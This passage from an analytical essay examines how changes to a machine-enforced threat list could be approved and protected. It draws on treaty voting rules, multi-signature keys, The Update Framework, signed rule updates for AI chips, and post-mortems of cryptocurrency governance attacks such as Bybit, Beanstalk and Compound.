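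The treaty allows its text to be amended by a three-fourths vote, so the sponsors could seek an amendment that would allow chemicals to be listed by vote too. On 12 May 2023 Nigeria asked for a vote on this amendment. Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to proceed and lost both appeals in secret ballots, with 90 and then 95 of 141 parties supporting the president. The vote on the amendment was also secret, at Russia's request, and the whole process took six hours.

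The proposal almost certainly failed by 92 votes to 40, seven short of the three-quarters majority it needed, though sources disagree about the count. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives 92 in favour out of 132 present and voting, which would make the threshold 99. Under the treaty, "present and voting" covers only parties that vote yes or no, so 40 must have voted against, and India also gave 40 as the number of opponents. OHS Reps' *Global*, a report on an Australian trade-union website, also puts the proposal seven votes short but gives only 32 votes against, which is almost certainly a mistake. With 124 votes cast, the proposal would have needed 93 and failed by one.

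A proposal passes under this rule if it has at least three yes votes for every no:

$$Y \geq 3N.$$

The sponsors had 92 votes and needed 120 to overcome the 40 against. They would have won if seven opponents had changed sides, if ten had abstained, or if 28 more governments had turned up and voted yes. An opponent who abstains therefore helps the proposal under this rule, whereas under a k-of-n rule with a fixed n, an abstention counts as a refusal. If changes to a threat list depended only on the votes cast, an adversary could also attack it by keeping honest delegates out of the room. If only twelve delegates voted, nine could change the list, however many belonged to the assembly. A minimum attendance would limit this, but would also let delegates block a change by staying away.

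Secret voting makes bribery less attractive because a buyer cannot easily check whether a bribed delegate voted as promised. But it also keeps defenders from seeing which delegates have suddenly changed their minds.

### The case for consensus

Union Aid Abroad-APHEDA, an Australian union aid organisation that campaigned for the amendment, says that Russia, China, the United States, India, Brazil, Argentina and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. The United States attended only as an observer and had no vote. Campaigners blamed industry for the result, and some of these countries do sell chemicals or asbestos. The opponents' arguments still deserve an answer, because a threat list would face the same ones.

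China argued that voting on matters of substance subjects the minority to the majority and harms all parties. India said that the 40 opponents represented more than half of the world's population. Nobody can check that figure exactly because the ballot was secret, but it is plausible, since the governments that asked for a delay included China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. Each party has one vote whatever its size, so a three-quarters majority of governments may represent a minority of people.

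Opponents also said that listing does more than provide information. Private certification schemes treat a Rotterdam listing as a sign of danger, and farmers may then pay more for a chemical or find it harder to buy. The EU pointed to its own study, which found little or no effect on the price or availability of four pesticides. The study is some evidence against the fear, but its sample is small and the EU supported the amendment.

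Others objected to the procedure. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had changed their text so much that they should have circulated it again six months before the meeting. China said the plan in effect amended the existing list, a change that requires consensus. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), an American observer warned of a troubling precedent and wanted more effort to find agreement. Supporters replied that they had already spent about a decade seeking agreement.

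Some defenders denied that the treaty was failing and cited the 54 chemicals on its list. This is their weakest argument, because the list had already reached 39 by 2006, and the parties added only 15 in the next 17 years while the queue of blocked recommendations grew.

The argument about minorities is much better, and it is stronger for a threat list than for the Rotterdam list. A mistaken Rotterdam listing causes paperwork and perhaps higher prices. An overbroad entry on a threat list could lead a shield to destroy a country's factories, so its government would reasonably want a veto. But leaving a threat off the list would also do far more harm than leaving a pesticide off Rotterdam's. Higher stakes make both errors worse, so they do not by themselves favour consensus. They do suggest giving an outvoted country some protection other than a veto, such as a right to have independent experts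 test the entry against its legitimate equipment.

### Votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission's Schedule lists which whales members may hunt, where and how many, and changing it takes three quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 the Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. With 25 votes in favour, opponents needed nine votes to block the change, two more than they had.

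Any government can join the Commission, so both sides could recruit new members to seek votes. The Commission had about fifteen members in the early 1970s and nearly forty by 1982, and many of the newcomers opposed whaling. From the 1990s, Japan gained the support of many small Caribbean, Pacific and West African states, several of which received Japanese aid.

To examine whether the aid bought votes, Miller and Dolšak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, and Strand and Tuman (2012), in *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization*, compared members' voting records with Japanese aid. Both found a link between receiving aid and siding with Japan. This does not prove that the aid bought votes, because Japan may prefer to help countries that already agree with it, and a poor island state that depends on fishing has its own reasons to want fisheries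 aid and resist catch limits. Japan has denied buying votes.

Other evidence makes it more believable that some votes were traded. Dominica's fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in 2000 over his government's support for Japan, and said Japan had used aid as pressure. In 2010 reporters from the *Sunday Times* posed as agents of a wealthy opponent of whaling, and officials from several pro-whaling countries discussed changing sides in return for aid. These discussions suggest that some votes were open to offers from either side, though they don't show that any were sold.

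The three-quarters rule limited what the recruits could achieve. In 2006 Japan's side won a non-binding declaration against the suspension of whaling by 33 votes to 32. Lifting the suspension itself against 32 opponents would have taken 96 votes. Blocking a change took far fewer recruits, because each vote against offset three in favour. In 2018 a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed with 39 votes for and 25 against.

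An adversary seeking control of a threat list could add delegates instead of capturing existing ones. A charter could fix the number of seats, or require as large a majority to admit a member as to amend the list.

Whaling is also the best example defenders of consensus have of what outvoted governments can do. Norway used its right to object to the 1982 decision and hunts whales commercially. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. If a country could withdraw its part of a shield in the same way, outvoting it might leave a gap in the defence.

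### Adding Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty list can change even under a demanding procedure. The treaty has schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, with the strictest controls on Schedule 1. In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. At the time, the schedules did not specifically list the Novichoks and had not changed since the treaty took effect in 1997.

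A proposed change first goes to the treaty organisation's Director-General for evaluation and then to its Executive Council of 41 states. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it passes without a vote. If a party objects, the full Conference tries to decide by consensus but can use a two-thirds majority. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties.

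In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichoks, and Russia made its own proposal the following month. The Council recommended the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia did not accept the recommendation, and the question went to the Conference, which adopted additions from both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020.

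One objector could slow this procedure but not stop it, because two thirds of the Conference could have overruled the objection. That probably encouraged a settlement, as did including some of Russia's entries. The case was also easier in one important respect than chrysotile or chlorpyrifos, because Novichoks have no significant civilian market to protect. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure would work for general-purpose equipment such as a DNA synthesiser.

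The change was also slow, taking effect almost 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the poisoning. The delay was tolerable because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules name it. A shield that acted only on its list would have had no such general rule during the negotiations.

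## Multi-party keys

Ministries and customs officers carry out the result of a treaty vote, but the machines in a shield would act on whatever file reached them. An adversary who lost a vote could therefore try sending them a forged threat list. Cryptography can defend against this by letting each machine check whether enough authorized parties approved a list and reject it if they did not.

The check relies on digital signatures. Each delegate has a private key, which she keeps secret and uses to sign files, and a public key, which anyone can use to check her signatures but not to make new ones. A signature matches only the exact file she signed, so it no longer matches if anyone changes even one character afterwards.

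### How a device counts approvals

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short algorithm for a k-of-n check. They wrote it for updating rules on AI chips, but it would work equally well for a threat list. The device stores the public keys of the n authorized signers and the number k. When a new list arrives with signatures attached, the device goes through these steps:

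1. It computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. It takes a signature and reads the name of the signer that comes with it.
3. It skips the signature if that signer is not authorized, or if it has already counted a valid signature from her.
4. It uses the signer's public key to test the signature against the hash, and adds one to the count if they match.
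5. It accepts the file as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the file.

Suppose a list needs signatures from seven of nine delegates and arrives with nine signatures attached. Six are valid and come from different delegates. The other three are a copy of one of those six, a signature from an outsider's key, and a delegate's signature on an earlier draft. The device counts six and rejects the list. Without the rule against counting a signer twice, an adversary with one stolen key could get a list accepted by attaching the same signature seven times.

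None of this requires a network connection. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, built a similar check for robots, whose owners can load signed software from a USB stick. Checking one signed package took about 80 microseconds on a laptop, so any noticeable delay in a multi-party scheme comes from the people who sign.

An adversary with physical access to the device could replace the stored keys or tamper with the circuit that runs the check. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when somebody breaks in. A shield's machines would need similar protection, but a machine that disables itself also stops defending people.

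### Separate signatures and split secrets

In that scheme every delegate has her own key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's method instead splits one secret into n shares. Any k shares are enough to rebuild the secret, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

In the 2-of-3 case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 5. Whoever makes the shares picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

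$$y = 5 + 3x,$$

and hands out three points on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. The holders of (1, 8) and (3, 14) work out that the slope is (14 − 8)/2 = 3, and that the line crosses the axis at 8 − 3 = 5. The holder of (2, 11) alone can draw a line from her point to any height on the axis. If she knows that the secret and slope are whole numbers, she can tell that the secret is odd, so real systems prevent this small leak by using remainders after division by a large prime number. For larger values of k, a curve replaces the line. A 7-of-9 split uses a polynomial of degree six, which seven points determine.

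Splitting one signing key among several people is a poor way to approve changes to a threat list. The holders must combine their shares to rebuild the key, and anyone who controls the computer they use can copy it and sign anything from then on. The signature does not show which holders took part. Removing a holder means creating a new key, because the old shares can still rebuild the old one.

More elaborate threshold schemes let the holders sign jointly without rebuilding the key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, thought that such schemes were often impractical to set up, and chose a list of separate signatures instead. The list gets longer with every signer, but this hardly matters with nine delegates.

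Shamir's method is more useful for backups. A delegate could split her own key among three safes and recover it from any two. If each safe had a 0.05 chance of losing its contents (an illustrative figure), her chance of losing the key would be about 0.007. But a thief could also rebuild her key from any two safes.

### The Update Framework

An old threat list would pass Petrie and Aarne's algorithm, because the signatures on it are still genuine. An adversary could send the shield last year's list, which lacks a weapon the delegates have since added. Software distributors face the same problem, and The Update Framework, an open-source design for distributing signed updates, addresses it in detail.

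Samuel and his co-authors designed the framework to survive the theft of some of its keys. Around August 2008, an intruder used a signing system at Red Hat, a software company, to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe inside special hardware, but it had no secure way to make its customers' computers stop trusting the malicious files. Samuel and his co-authors concluded that an adversary who can get any file signed is as dangerous as one who has stolen the key.

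The framework divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and its own threshold:

- Root keys sign a file that names the keys and threshold for every role, including root itself.
- Targets keys sign a description of the files to install, including their hashes. For a shield, the main such file would be the threat list.
- Snapshot keys sign a record of which versions of the targets files belong together.
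- A timestamp key signs a frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest.

| Attack | What it would do to a shield | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Install a list that the delegates never approved | Threshold of signatures |
| Rollback | Bring back an old list that lacks a newer weapon | Version numbers that may not go down |
| Freeze | Keep resending the current list so that a new entry never arrives | Expiry dates, especially on the timestamp |
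| Mix-and-match | Combine new entries with outdated exemptions | Snapshot |
| Fast-forward | Raise version numbers so high that honest updates look old | New timestamp or snapshot keys, after which the device forgets the false numbers |

Separate roles limit what an adversary can do with each stolen key. With the timestamp key alone, the adversary can keep a device on an old list only until one of the other signed files expires. With the snapshot key as well, the adversary can also carry out mix-and-match attacks. To install a forged list without the root keys, the adversary needs the timestamp key, the snapshot key and a threshold of targets keys. In practice, the targets threshold may have to provide most of the protection, because some projects let servers sign the timestamp and snapshot files automatically, and an adversary who breaks into those servers can use their keys.

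The root keys can replace all the others, so their holders should store them offline and use them rarely. If an adversary steals fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can sign a new root file that leaves out the stolen keys. A device accepts this file only if it has enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. For example, if the old file set a threshold of two and the new file sets a threshold of three, the new file needs at least two signatures from keys listed in the old file and at least three from keys listed in the new one. A device that has been offline for years can catch up by checking each root file against the one before it.

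This fails if the adversary steals a full threshold of root keys, because the device then cannot distinguish the adversary's root file from an honest one. According to the framework's specification, recovering safely is nearly impossible. Somebody has to deliver new keys by another route, which for a shield might mean visiting every machine.

Expiry dates also have a drawback, which is that somebody has to keep signing. The Update Framework's *Security* page adopts the principle that trust should lapse unless someone renews it, but the right period differs by role. Samuel and his co-authors suggest that a timestamp might last a day or two where servers copy files once a day, while a root file could last several years, since using root keys often would expose them to theft. Expiry also depends on an accurate clock, so an adversary who can set a machine's clock back can hide a freeze.

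A device that detects a freeze can report that its list is out of date, but an adversary who blocks every channel can still keep a new entry from arriving. Fallback rules cover what the shield should do next, once the list has expired without an agreed successor.

### Signed rules for AI chips

Software companies usually choose their own signers, but the signers for a threat list would include rival governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) probably contains the closest worked-out proposal for that situation. It proposes fitting AI chips with a "guarantee processor", a small tamper-protected computer that enforces agreed rules about what the chips may do. The rules would have to change as AI changed, and each state would worry about what its rivals might write into them.

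In the basic design, every update needs the signatures of all the named approvers. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and manufacturers would put the approvers' public keys into the processor during assembly. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Any approver can refuse an update, so no group can use the rules against another approver. But a new restriction passes only when even the approver most willing to accept risk thinks it necessary, and adding approvers tends to slow agreement.

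The alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which some states could have more votes than others and a large company might negotiate a vote of its own. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block an update alone. Otherwise, a coalition could pass a rule that slowed down a kind of chip or AI model used mainly by one rival, perhaps to force that rival to share its technology. There is no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. Aarne and Petrie say a veto takes n − k votes, but it actually takes n − k + 1.

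They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could prevent one state from gaining too much power. States might accept such a rule if none knew which of them would be outvoted.

The forecast about vetoes is plausible, but it rests on an untested argument about bargaining incentives. The evidence from treaties is mixed. Russia fought majority voting under the Rotterdam Convention, yet it belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, where two thirds of the members can overrule an objector. A machine-enforced list gives governments a stronger reason to want a veto, since an outvoted government could not tell its officials to ignore the new entry.

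These vetoes would be a serious drawback for a threat list. If five approvers must all sign and each has an independent 0.1 chance of being under an adversary's control (again an illustrative assumption), the adversary can block any change with probability 0.41. Moving to a k-of-n rule may help less than the number of keys suggests. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among independent representatives, but expect the state to make them vote as a bloc. If three states each appoint and control three of nine delegates, a seven-vote rule gives every state a veto, because the other two have only six votes between them.

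### One fault, nine keys

Under the earlier assumption that an adversary captures each delegate independently with probability 0.1, the chance of a forced change under a 7-of-9 rule was about 0.000003. Now suppose there is also a 0.01 chance that one shared fault puts every signing key in the adversary's hands. This would be a *common-cause failure*, one fault or attack that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The chance of a forced change becomes

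$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000003 \approx 0.01,$$

which is more than 3,000 times higher. Requiring all nine signatures would barely change this figure, because the shared fault supplies all nine. The shared fault would have to be about as rare as three in a million before independent captures mattered as much.

Cryptocurrency provides real cases, because many of its services protect large sums with multi-party keys. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) attributes the 2022 theft of $624 million from the Ronin network to the compromise of five of its nine validators' keys. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a study of thefts from blockchain bridges, includes the Shibarium bridge, where ten of twelve keys were reportedly stored in one cloud account. An intruder who got into that account would have had ten keys at once. Samuel and his co-authors likewise note that when small organisations store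 keys together, the keys are only as secure as a single key.

Storing keys separately isn't enough if the signers all use the same software or equipment. In November 2026, an attacker took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange network. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which relays the company's report, a flaw in an outside networking library let the attacker extract key shares from validators' machines. Shared hardware suppliers can create the same weakness. Molly White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes thefts from more than 300 wallets that store keys offline, apparently all sold by one reseller. At least one contained an unauthorized implant. Those wallets had separate owners, but a shield whose delegates all bought from that reseller would have been exposed in the same way.

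The obvious remedy is to diversify the signers, and Samuel and his co-authors recommend varying the types of keys and the software that generates them. Suppose three suppliers each equip three of the nine delegates, and each supplier has an independent 0.01 chance of a fault that exposes all its customers' keys. The chance of a forced change falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001. However, a fault at any one supplier now gives the adversary three delegates' keys, enough to block a change, so the chance of a blocked change rises from about 0.06 to 0.08.

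The devices that check signatures could share a fault too. For the AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest two guarantee processors, made by different blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They think the extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Locking is safe for a chip that might break the rules, but on a shield it would let either manufacturer switch off the defence by making its processor's output differ.

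### When signers cannot see what they are signing

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Moving the funds required approval from at least three signers, and the thieves obtained valid approvals without stealing any signer's key.

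The attackers reached Bybit through Safe{Wallet}, the outside service that Bybit's staff used to review and sign transfers. They compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the page that displayed transactions. The signers saw a routine transfer, but the data they signed gave the attackers' code control of the wallet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* names North Korean operatives as the thieves and says the altered page targeted only Bybit's wallets, so other customers had no reason to raise an alarm.

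*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out that the thieves did not break the multi-signature cryptography, which correctly confirmed that the required signers had approved the transaction's exact bytes. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same interface to approve transactions. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* notes that auditors had examined the wallet's underlying contract but not that interface.

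A threat list could be attacked the same way Bybit was. Nine delegates might read on their screens that they are adding a virus, while the file they sign deletes one. Delegates who changed the list once a month could examine each file more carefully than staff who approve transfers all the time. But Bybit's loss was visible almost at once, while a missing entry on a threat list might go unnoticed until an attack.

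On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, using transactions that members of its security council had signed in advance. Any two of the council's five members could approve an action. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attackers deceived two members into signing transactions that transferred administrative control. Most transactions on that network expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely, so the attackers could hold them until they were ready. The research firm Four Pillars reports that Drift had moved to new signing arrangements on 27 March, and that the attackers then regained access to signers under them. Drift had not published a full account when the security company BlockSec wrote its analysis, so some details may change.

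Replacing keys was not enough, because the attackers could deceive the new signers too. Each approval of a change to a threat list should name the version being replaced and expire soon if unused. An adversary could then no longer collect signatures over several months and use them after the delegates had forgotten them.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends guarding against altered screens with a second check on a separate, secure computer. The signer computes the hash there and compares it byte by byte with the one on her signing device. A hash only confirms that two files match, so she also needs software that independently translates the file into terms she can understand. *Intent-Bound Authorization* proposes that independent signers decode the effects of the exact bytes they are signing, and that operations like the one used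 against Bybit go through a separate procedure. Similarly, a file submitted as a routine new entry to a threat list should not be able to change the signers' keys.

These checks work only if people do them. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) reports that many wallet users click through signing prompts as if they were routine confirmations. Its evidence is about ordinary users rather than trained delegates, but a delegate who has approved a hundred harmless files may well stop reading them carefully.

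### Lost keys and coerced holders

Under a 7-of-9 rule, losing three keys freezes the threat list as effectively as the capture of three delegates. In The Update Framework, the root holders can replace lost targets keys, but if too many root keys are lost, nobody can sign a replacement that the machines will accept. An adversary who wants only to block changes could therefore destroy keys instead of stealing them. Backing up the keys reduces this danger but increases the risk of theft.

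A signature doesn't show whether the signer was threatened. Samuel and his co-authors describe a related danger, that a government could compel a certificate authority, a company that vouches for other people's keys, to issue a false certificate. Choosing delegates who live under different governments reduces the number that any one government can coerce. Keeping keys in vaults that take two people to open also helps, because a kidnapper who seizes a delegate at home does not get her key. But honest delegates will also have to travel to the vaults before they can sign a response to a new virus.

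### What the signers have to check

A valid set of signatures shows that particular keys approved a particular file, but not that the change is wise or that the signers understood it. Samuel et al. assume that the organisation producing the updates has sound internal procedures. Qin et al. exclude from their security claims the case where every trusted publisher signs malicious software. Both are reasonable limits for a tool that checks signatures. But if the same forged report persuades seven honest delegates that a weapon is harmless, the machines will accept an update that removes the weapon from the list.

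Testing the list against simulated attacks before signing may catch such a mistake, or an altered file, but every check takes time. Suppose each of nine delegates independently has a 0.8 chance of signing a warranted change within a day. Under a 7-of-9 rule, the change passes that day with probability 0.74, compared with 0.98 if five signatures are enough and 0.13 if all nine are required. If travelling to an offline key and checking the file on a second computer lowers each delegate's chance to 0.6 a day, the probability that the change passes under the 7-of-9 rule is 0.23 on the first day and 0.84 by the end of the second. A day's delay matters little when the delegates are removing an obsolete entry, but it could lead to many deaths when they are adding a virus that has already begun to spread.

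## Waiting periods and emergency routes

A charter can require a *waiting period*, a fixed time between the approval of a change and its taking effect. This gives people outside the procedure a chance to discover, before any machine loads the new threat list, that an adversary bought the votes or that a forged report fooled the delegates who signed.

A waiting period helps only if somebody examines the change, sees what is wrong with it, and can stop or escape it. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on the Ethereum blockchain, and moved its money into a copy of the fund. The copy happened to lock the money for 28 days. According to Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities*, this gave Ethereum's users time to organise a switch to a new version of Ethereum itself. Some users objected and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

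### Vetoes, exits and second votes

A charter can combine the delay with a veto. ENS, which registers names on Ethereum, created a Security Council that can cancel an approved proposal during its delay but cannot start or alter one. Whoever captured the council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council, so the ENS community limited the veto to two years, after which anyone can remove it.

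A threat list would face the same danger. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, an adversary could block a change that needs seven of nine votes with probability 0.05. If one more person could veto the change, and also had a 0.1 chance of being under the adversary's control, that probability would rise to 0.15. If a veto instead required five members of an eight-member council, it would add less than 0.001, but five people would have to agree before the waiting period ended.

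Delays also let users of a financial service withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect, which Dotcom gives as a reason for having them. A delay before changes to a threat list would protect people in this way against only some hostile changes. If the delegates approved an overbroad entry, a factory owner could use the wait to switch off the equipment that the shield would otherwise destroy. If they removed a virus from the list, nobody could use the wait to escape, because the virus could reach people anywhere.

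Some constitutions require a second vote after an election has changed parliament's membership. Sweden's main constitutional law, the Instrument of Government, requires parliament to pass an amendment twice in identical wording, with a general election in between. A simple majority is enough each time. The proposal must normally reach parliament at least nine months before the election, and a third of the members can put it to a referendum on election day. Denmark also requires two votes separated by an election, followed by a referendum in which at least 40 percent of the electorate must vote yes.

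Voting twice can protect against both forced and blocked changes better than raising the threshold for a single vote. Suppose five of nine delegates must approve a change, and then five of nine new delegates must approve it again. Under the same illustrative assumptions, the adversary can force a change with probability 0.0000008 and block one with probability 0.002. With a single vote and a threshold of seven, those probabilities are 0.000003 and 0.05.

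Waiting for a second group to decide causes delay, and Sweden's ordinary elections are four years apart. The advantage of a second decision also disappears if the second group isn't really new. An adversary who controls the ministry that appoints both groups doesn't have to rely on chance to win the second decision.

### Choosing the length of the wait

A simple model shows what a longer wait gains and costs. Suppose that people examining a hostile change detect it at a constant rate λ per day, so that the mean detection time is 1/λ days. The chance that it survives a wait of T days undetected is

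$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If detection takes ten days on average, a hostile change survives a two-day wait with probability 0.82 and a thirty-day wait with probability 0.05.

The best wait also depends on how often changes come and what they cost. Let a be the number of hostile changes approved each year and b the number of warranted ones. Let V be the loss from a hostile change that takes effect, and c the loss from delaying a warranted change by one day. If detection always stops a hostile change, the expected loss per year is

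$$L(T) = aVe^{-\lambda T} + bcT.$$

The first term falls as the wait gets longer, and the second rises. An extra day saves λaVe^(−λT) by catching more hostile changes and costs bc by delaying warranted ones. The best wait makes these equal, which gives

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\lambda aV}{bc}\right).$$

If λaV is no greater than bc, the logarithm is zero or negative and the best wait is zero, because even the first day of waiting does at least as much harm as it prevents.

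Suppose there is one hostile change every hundred years and twelve warranted changes a year, and a hostile change does 100,000 times as much harm as delaying a warranted one by a day (c). With a mean detection time of ten days, the best wait is about 21 days. The table shows how the best wait changes with the speed of detection. Losses are in units of c, and with no wait the yearly loss would be 1,000.

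| Mean detection time | Best wait | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 65 |
| 10 days | 21 days | 374 |
| 30 days | 31 days | 728 |
| 60 days | 20 days | 957 |
| 90 days | 0 days | 1,000 |

Slow detection doesn't always justify a long wait. When detecting a hostile change takes 90 days on average, waiting delays every warranted change and catches too few hostile ones to be worthwhile. Faster detection allows a shorter wait and a much smaller loss, so paying skilled people to examine pending changes may achieve more than lengthening the wait.

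The model overstates the benefit of waiting in several ways. If defenders stop only half of the hostile changes they detect, the best wait in the ten-day case falls from 21 days to 14. If they stop fewer than about one in eight, it falls to zero. Defenders may also need time to act after they detect a change. If they need a week, a shorter wait achieves nothing, and the best wait grows to 28 days. An adversary can also choose a moment when detection is slow. A two-day wait that begins on a Friday evening may give reviewers almost no working time.

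### Beanstalk

In April 2022 an attacker took control of decision-making at Beanstalk, which issues a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar. Users voted in proportion to their deposits, and an approved proposal could run any code, including code that moved everyone's deposits.

gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis* describes two routes for a Beanstalk proposal. On the ordinary route, a proposal could take effect only after the voting period, which LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit* puts at seven days. On the emergency route, anyone could carry out a proposal after one day if it had two thirds of the votes. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* lists the four conditions that the software checked, none of which concerned whether there was an emergency: the proposal had started and had not been carried out, 24 hours had passed, voting was still open, and support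 had reached two thirds.

The attack went as follows:

1. On 16 April the attacker made a deposit large enough to submit proposals. One would send Beanstalk's deposits to the attacker, and another would send $250,000 to Ukraine's official cryptocurrency address.
2. The attacker waited for a day.
3. On 17 April the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction.
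4. The attacker deposited the borrowed money and received more than 78 percent of the votes.
5. The attacker used the emergency route, which carried out the first proposal at once.
6. The attacker repaid the loans from the money drained out of Beanstalk and kept the rest.

The last four steps took place in one transaction. The survey *SoK* (2024) puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), an account by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, says the thief took about $77 million of users' assets. The $182 million figure includes Beanstalk's own tokens, which lost most of their value.

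The two-thirds requirement was meant to compensate for the shorter wait, but it only made the attacker borrow more money, which cost little because the loans lasted for a single transaction. The 24-hour wait also began when the proposal was submitted, when the attacker had few votes, and the proposal was executed immediately after the decisive vote. An hour's delay after the vote would probably have defeated this attack, because the attacker needed the stolen deposits to repay the loans.

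The day before the vote might still have been enough if somebody had understood the proposals. Halborn, a security company, says the malicious proposal "apparently went unnoticed." But Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers told users they had thought it "very strange" without realising that an attack was in progress. The developers' account is better evidence of what they noticed, although it also makes them look less careless. In the model, detection has to mean recognising an attack, because noticing something odd did not stop this one.

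*The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had already described a similar possible attack on Maker, another cryptocurrency project. The researchers warned Maker in February 2020 that flash loans increased the risk, and three days later Maker announced a 24-hour delay.

An adversary could briefly control the delegates who approve changes to a threat list. A kidnapper might hold their families for an afternoon, or a short-lived coup might replace a government's representatives. If an approved change took effect only after three weeks, and the delegates could withdraw their approval during that time, the adversary would have to keep control for that long.

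After the attack, Beanstalk gave a group of key-holders the power to carry out proposals. A two-thirds vote could still pass an emergency proposal after 24 hours, but the key-holders could disregard a vote distorted by a flash loan. Later, too few users were voting for any change to pass, according to a proposal for a lower threshold on Goverland, a site for following such votes.

### Compound's Proposal 289

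Under the published rules of Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, holders of its COMP tokens had two days to review a proposal and three days to vote on it. An approved proposal then waited another two days before anyone could carry it out, so the process took at least a week.

In 2024 the pseudonymous investor Humpy and an associated group, the Golden Boys, proposed moving 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into their own investment scheme. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) dates the proposal to 24 July, and Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reports that it passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with only 57 addresses voting. Humpy called it a genuine investment, and it broke none of Compound's rules. Critics called it an attack because the group would control the tokens and the votes attached to them.

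The critics had noticed the danger more than two months before the vote. In May, Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, had warned that a new delegate held 325,333 votes, more than 81 percent of the minimum needed to pass a proposal. Two smaller requests from the group had already failed. But after the vote, the opponents had no way to stop the result. Nobody except the proposer could cancel a proposal unless the proposer's own voting power fell below a set level.

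An hour after the vote, the opponents filed Proposal 290, which would have given a group of community members the power to cancel approved proposals. It could not pass in time to stop the transfer, because it needed at least a week and the transfer needed only two days. But in *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues pointed out that the two-day delay still helped. By their figures, Compound would record everybody's voting power for Proposal 290 about three hours before the Golden Boys could receive the new tokens.

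This gave the opponents something to bargain with. On 29 July a Compound representative offered to pay 30 percent of the service's reserves to people who committed their COMP tokens to a new scheme, if Humpy cancelled Proposal 289. According to Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*, the offer was due to lapse just before midnight, after which Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290. Humpy accepted. Rekt dates the cancellation to 29 July, and The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reported on the morning of 30 July that blockchain data confirmed it. The cancellation came within about two days of the vote and before anyone moved the money.

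OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* gives the warnings too much credit when it says that its team "prevented" the attack. The proposal passed despite them, and its cancellation depended on the proposer's consent. The delay allowed enough time for a deal, which required a concession. For a threat list, a similar deal might mean exempting an adversary in return for its agreement not to delete an entry.

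Compound later gave a community group the power to cancel malicious proposals. That power expired on 17 February 2025, and nobody proposed restoring it until 26 March, according to Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025). Compound again had a waiting period without this veto for more than five weeks. In February 2026, the Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) proposed extending the power to 2030, and voters agreed.

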